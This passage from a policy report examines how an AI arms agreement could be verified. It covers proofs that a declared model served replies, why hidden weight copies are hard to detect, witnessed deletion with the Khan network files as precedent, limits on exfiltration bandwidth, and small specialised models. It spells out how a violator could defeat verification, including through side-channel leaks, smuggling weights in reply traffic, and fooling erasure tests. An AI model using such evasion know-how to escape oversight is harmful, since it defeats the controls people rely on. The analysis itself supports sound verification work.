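| Chip time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Time to prepare the commitment | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |

FlashProve is much faster than earlier work. The experiment that Cankaya used for his cost estimates proved about 2.5 tokens a second, on an older chip and with a much smaller model. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Maverick itself, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, the same number would take about nine seconds of chip time.

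An overhead of 72 times rules out proving every reply, but a verifier needs only a sample. One H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in under eight hours, and 3,000 successful checks would limit false requests to about 0.1 percent, the same as for re-running. The owner would have to commit to its records before the verifier chose the sample, and the hashes from network taps could ensure this. Anthropic says such proofs could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

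The proof covers less than its description suggests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, notes that by default the proof checks a single token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but applies a looser test. The program does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their replies, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were a complete, shorter one. Like most earlier systems, it also reveals the model's architecture.

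A bigger obstacle is that providers do not serve the whole-number version to users. Its most likely next token differs from that of the normal 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of test texts and 9.4 percent in another. If the differences were independent, even at the lower rate a 100-token reply would match throughout with a probability of 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's most likely token at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail the strict test unless it also served users the whole-number version.

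Such a switch may be tolerable. Sable also uses a whole-number version of each model, and its versions of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Sable can prove whole replies, including random sampling, with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. However, it doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model. Another preprint, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), claims to prove replies from models exactly as companies serve them, with random sampling, while keeping the weights secret. That would remove the obstacle, but the supporting tests are Song's own.

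A verifier also has to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. If the provider supplies the commitment, the proof shows only that the provider used the same model each time. If the model's weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute the commitment, at least in Sable. For a secret model, an inspector or auditor would have to be present when the owner computes the commitment.

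Like the earlier systems, these cover only declared work. But they could show whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated, a question that matters to safety auditors and is described in *AViD Workshop 2026*.

### Looking for other copies

Inspectors can account for uranium because nobody can copy it. If a plant's records balance, it is unlikely that enough uranium for a bomb is missing. Inspectors can't account for model weights this way, because the owner can make a thousand copies of a file without changing the original or its hash.

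Random sampling does not help much either. It works well when a violation involves many items, such as thousands of missing chips, but a hidden model fits on one drive. If one drive out of *N* holds the copy and inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of finding it is *n*/*N*. A data center with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers and might have 100,000 drives, so inspectors would have to check 95,000 of them for a 95 percent chance. Even then, they would have searched only one building, and the copy could be in an office safe or in another country.

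Inspectors might also fail to recognize a hidden copy of the weights if they found it. An encrypted file looks like random numbers to anyone without the key, and the owner can split it into pieces and store them in different places. Suppose a search of a whole country had a 1 percent chance of finding a hidden copy. A government that thought there was a 20 percent chance that a copy existed would still put the chance at 19.8 percent after a search that found nothing.

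Inspectors could firmly conclude that no other copy exists only if they had an unbroken record of the file from the moment training began. They have kept this kind of record, called continuity of knowledge, for spent nuclear fuel, but each fuel assembly is heavy, radioactive and easy to see on camera. A gap of 14 minutes in the record would be long enough for someone to copy a model.

### Wiped memory and witnessed deletion

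Computer scientists call the kind of memory wipe Amodo has tried a "proof of secure erasure". It shows that a particular device erased its memory during the test. A device can defeat the test by getting the answers from another machine, so designers used to assume that the device was completely cut off. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) showed in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that complete isolation is unnecessary as long as any connection to an outside helper is slow.

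Wiping a data center's machines is useful if the site's connections are also restricted. Suppose a violator could smuggle in data at 5 kbit/s. In a week it could bring in about 380 MB, roughly half a percent of a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. If inspectors wiped every machine weekly, the violator would have to keep starting again. But the wipe would miss an undeclared hard drive inside a server, so inspectors would also need to open some servers at random. Wiping also doesn't affect data that has already left the site, because whoever receives it can keep collecting pieces until the model is complete.

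The parties could also watch an owner delete a model. The best precedent comes from the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In 2004, Swiss investigators seized computer files from three suspected members of the network, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs. The encrypted files totaled more than 1,000 MB, small enough to fit on a memory stick. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that investigators found designs for a nuclear warhead smaller and more sophisticated than the one Khan had sold to Libya.

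In November 2007 the Swiss government decided to destroy the files, and the IAEA oversaw the work. At the end of 2008, the Federal Prosecutor's office found copies of some of them in its own archives. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the copies included 58 pages on how to make nuclear weapons. The government had not known it still held them, even though it wanted the files destroyed and had international experts watching.

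The warhead design had probably spread much further. Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that it had reportedly also turned up in Bangkok and several other cities, on computers linked to the network. A senior agency official told Albright that others were bound to have received it, and asked how the authorities could recover the designs without knowing who had them. In its September 2008 report on Libya, the agency said that the network had put most of its sensitive documents into electronic form. The Los Angeles Times (2008) noted that people could now send them by email or carry them on memory sticks.

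Witnessed deletion still has some value because it removes a known copy, though it does not reduce the number of undeclared ones. Anyone later found to have kept another copy cannot claim to have misunderstood the rules. If the deleted copy was the only one on a site's servers, the owner has to transfer the model back before using it there, and monitors might notice the transfer.

The Khan case also shows why nuclear inspections were still useful when designs were missing. Nobody could build a warhead without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors could look for the plants that make them. The agency could therefore report that Libya's capabilities were unsuited to making weapon components, according to Dawn, though it could not say who else had the network's designs. Model weights similarly need AI chips to run, but this is a weaker constraint, because a stolen model is a finished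 product that runs on hardware already in use all over the world, while a stolen warhead design still leaves years of work for hundreds of people.

### Keeping the first copy in

If nobody can find copies of the weights afterwards, the parties could try to prevent the first copy from being made. They would have to tap the cables and also limit hidden leaks to a few kilobits per second. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the equipment for this would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the computers, far less than blocking all leaks. The table shows what a leak of 5 kbit/s would mean for models of different sizes.

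| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | File size | Copying time at 10 Gbit/s | Copying time at 5 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 2 | 2.2 GB | 2 seconds | 41 days |
| 70 billion | 1 | 70 GB | 56 seconds | 3.5 years |
| 400 billion | 0.5 | 200 GB | 3 minutes | 10 years |
| 1.05 trillion | 1 | 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 53 years |

This protects the largest models well, since the file would be out of date long before it was complete, but it fails for small ones. The estimate of what the defences can achieve is also tentative, because it comes from three weeks of research and nobody has tried to break the proposed arrangement. MIRI assumes guards, cameras, unannounced inspections and an owner who loses everything if caught once, so the verifier has many chances to catch the owner and needs to succeed only once.

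Weights can also leak through permitted traffic. If a data center sends a million replies a day, each of 4 KB, that is 4 GB a day, so smuggling out a 1.05 TB weight file in place of real replies would take at least 262 days. A service with a billion replies a day could send the whole file in about six hours. At that volume, the parties would have to check that the replies are the model's output, for instance by re-running a sample.

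Outsiders can also reconstruct part of a model without access to its weights file. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The smaller model would have different weights and a different hash from the original. An agreement that banned "copies" of a model would have to specify whether it also banned imitations, and inspectors would find it hard to tell an imitation from a model developed independently.

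Companies already want to protect their weights from theft, and researchers at RAND, an American research organization, have defined five levels of security for doing so. The highest is meant to withstand attacks by the best-resourced spy agencies, with a thousand people or more working on them. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that nobody yet has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that attackers can't extract its weights.

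Under an arms agreement, the owner itself may want a hidden copy. The company's guards are no protection against that, so the other side would need its own monitors at the exits. They would have to arrive before training finished, because guarding the data center would not secure a copy the owner had already saved elsewhere. Limits on outgoing data could therefore support an agreement about future models, particularly ones trained in a data center under joint guard from the start, but they come too late for every model that exists today.

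### What a hidden copy needs to run

Stored model weights do nothing until someone runs them on chips with enough memory to hold them. An H100 has 80 GB, so a 1.05 TB model needs at least 14 of them, which means two standard eight-chip servers. At 1.3 kW per chip, the two servers would draw about 21 kW, which many office buildings could supply without anyone noticing.

The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, so anyone with a copy of a trillion-parameter model could run it on that many chips without having to register them.

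Serving a large public would take many more chips than serving a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 chips together generate 5,000 tokens a second and each user needs 5,000 tokens a day, though these rates vary widely between models. One such cluster could serve about 86,000 people, while 100 million people would need about 18,500 chips and 24 MW. Inspectors with a chip register would have a fair chance of noticing the larger service, and its customers would know about it anyway. An intelligence agency with 10,000 analysts would need only a fraction of one unregistered cluster.

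Detecting mass use of a model helps more if the parties fear dangers that require many chips, such as the model replacing millions of workers or running a huge research program. It helps less if they fear that a small team will use the model to design a weapon or break into a power grid, because a few servers may be enough for that.

### A model trained on 16 chips

Small specialized models fall outside even the limits on training. The Chinese company Chang Guang operates Jilin-1, a large constellation of commercial imaging satellites. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the company trained to interpret its images, for tasks such as recognizing objects and detecting changes on the ground. Training took 150 days on 16 Nvidia A800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with an earlier set of American export rules. The five models have 2.1 billion parameters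 in total. The largest has 1.1 billion, which would take up 2.2 GB at two bytes per parameter.

An A800 has roughly a third of an H100's peak speed, so the cluster is equivalent to about five H100s. At 40 percent utilization, 150 days of work comes to about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require monitoring of any training run above 10²² FLOP, which probably includes this one. But their register would not have included the cluster, because it is well below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have had to learn of the run from the company, which did publish a paper about it.

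In May 2026, the United States sanctioned Chang Guang, accusing it of supplying satellite images that enabled Iranian strikes on American forces. China's foreign ministry denies that Chinese commercial satellites had any connection with the strikes. Business Today, relaying a CNBC investigation in December, reported that it remained unclear whether anyone had used CGEarthEye to process images of the targets. It also observed that others can copy such a model once it is trained and pass it to another country, where tracking the original chips does not help.

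That conclusion holds whatever happened in Iran. An agreement that required Chang Guang to surrender its 16 chips would not affect copies of the model, and a violator could run the largest version on a single good desktop computer. Yi and colleagues also promised to publish the weights and code. The case is less informative about leading general-purpose models, for which controlling chips remains useful because they need thousands of times more computing to train and far more memory to run.

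### Code, methods and data

The other parts of an AI program are no easier to confine. Training code is much smaller than the model it produces. If the essential code were 10 MB, it could leak out at 5 kbit/s in less than five hours, so the restrictions that protect a large weights file would not protect the code.

Methods are even harder to check because researchers carry them in their heads. Inspectors face the same problem with biological weapons, since no one can confiscate what a scientist knows about growing anthrax. Much of the knowledge about AI methods is also already public. The CGEarthEye paper lists the number of layers in each model, the training steps and the equipment, and it takes part of its training strategy from a published American method. Whenever a more efficient method is leaked or published, a violator has fewer chips to hide.

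The training text for a large language model might come to 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 TB at four bytes each. Copying it would take 13 hours over a 10 Gbit/s connection and about 3,000 years at 5 kbit/s, but most of it comes from websites and books that a rival can collect for itself. Some data is much harder to replace. Chang Guang selected 15 million images with 0.75 m pixels from its own archive, and anyone without a similar satellite fleet would have to buy or steal something comparable. An owner can use hashes and a partial re-run of the training to prove that it trained a declared model on declared data. Showing that nobody else has the data is as difficult as showing that nobody else has the weights.

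### Openly released weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, no one can control who has them. Anyone who accepts Meta's license can download Llama 4 Maverick from the website Hugging Face, so outsiders can repeat the FlashProve tests. There is no list of everyone who has passed the model on. If governments later decided it was too dangerous, they could make websites remove it, but they could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. A ban in two countries would leave it available in all the others.

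Such a ban could still restrict what large data centers do. Inspectors could require monitored sites to run only approved models and check a sample of their work, which would keep a banned model off most of the world's AI chips. Publication makes these checks slightly easier because the verifier can compare against its own copy rather than relying on the owner's word. But owners of small clusters could keep running the model or train it further for a new purpose, which usually takes far less computing than the original training. A rule against possessing a model has to take effect before the model is released, because afterward regulators can control only the chips.
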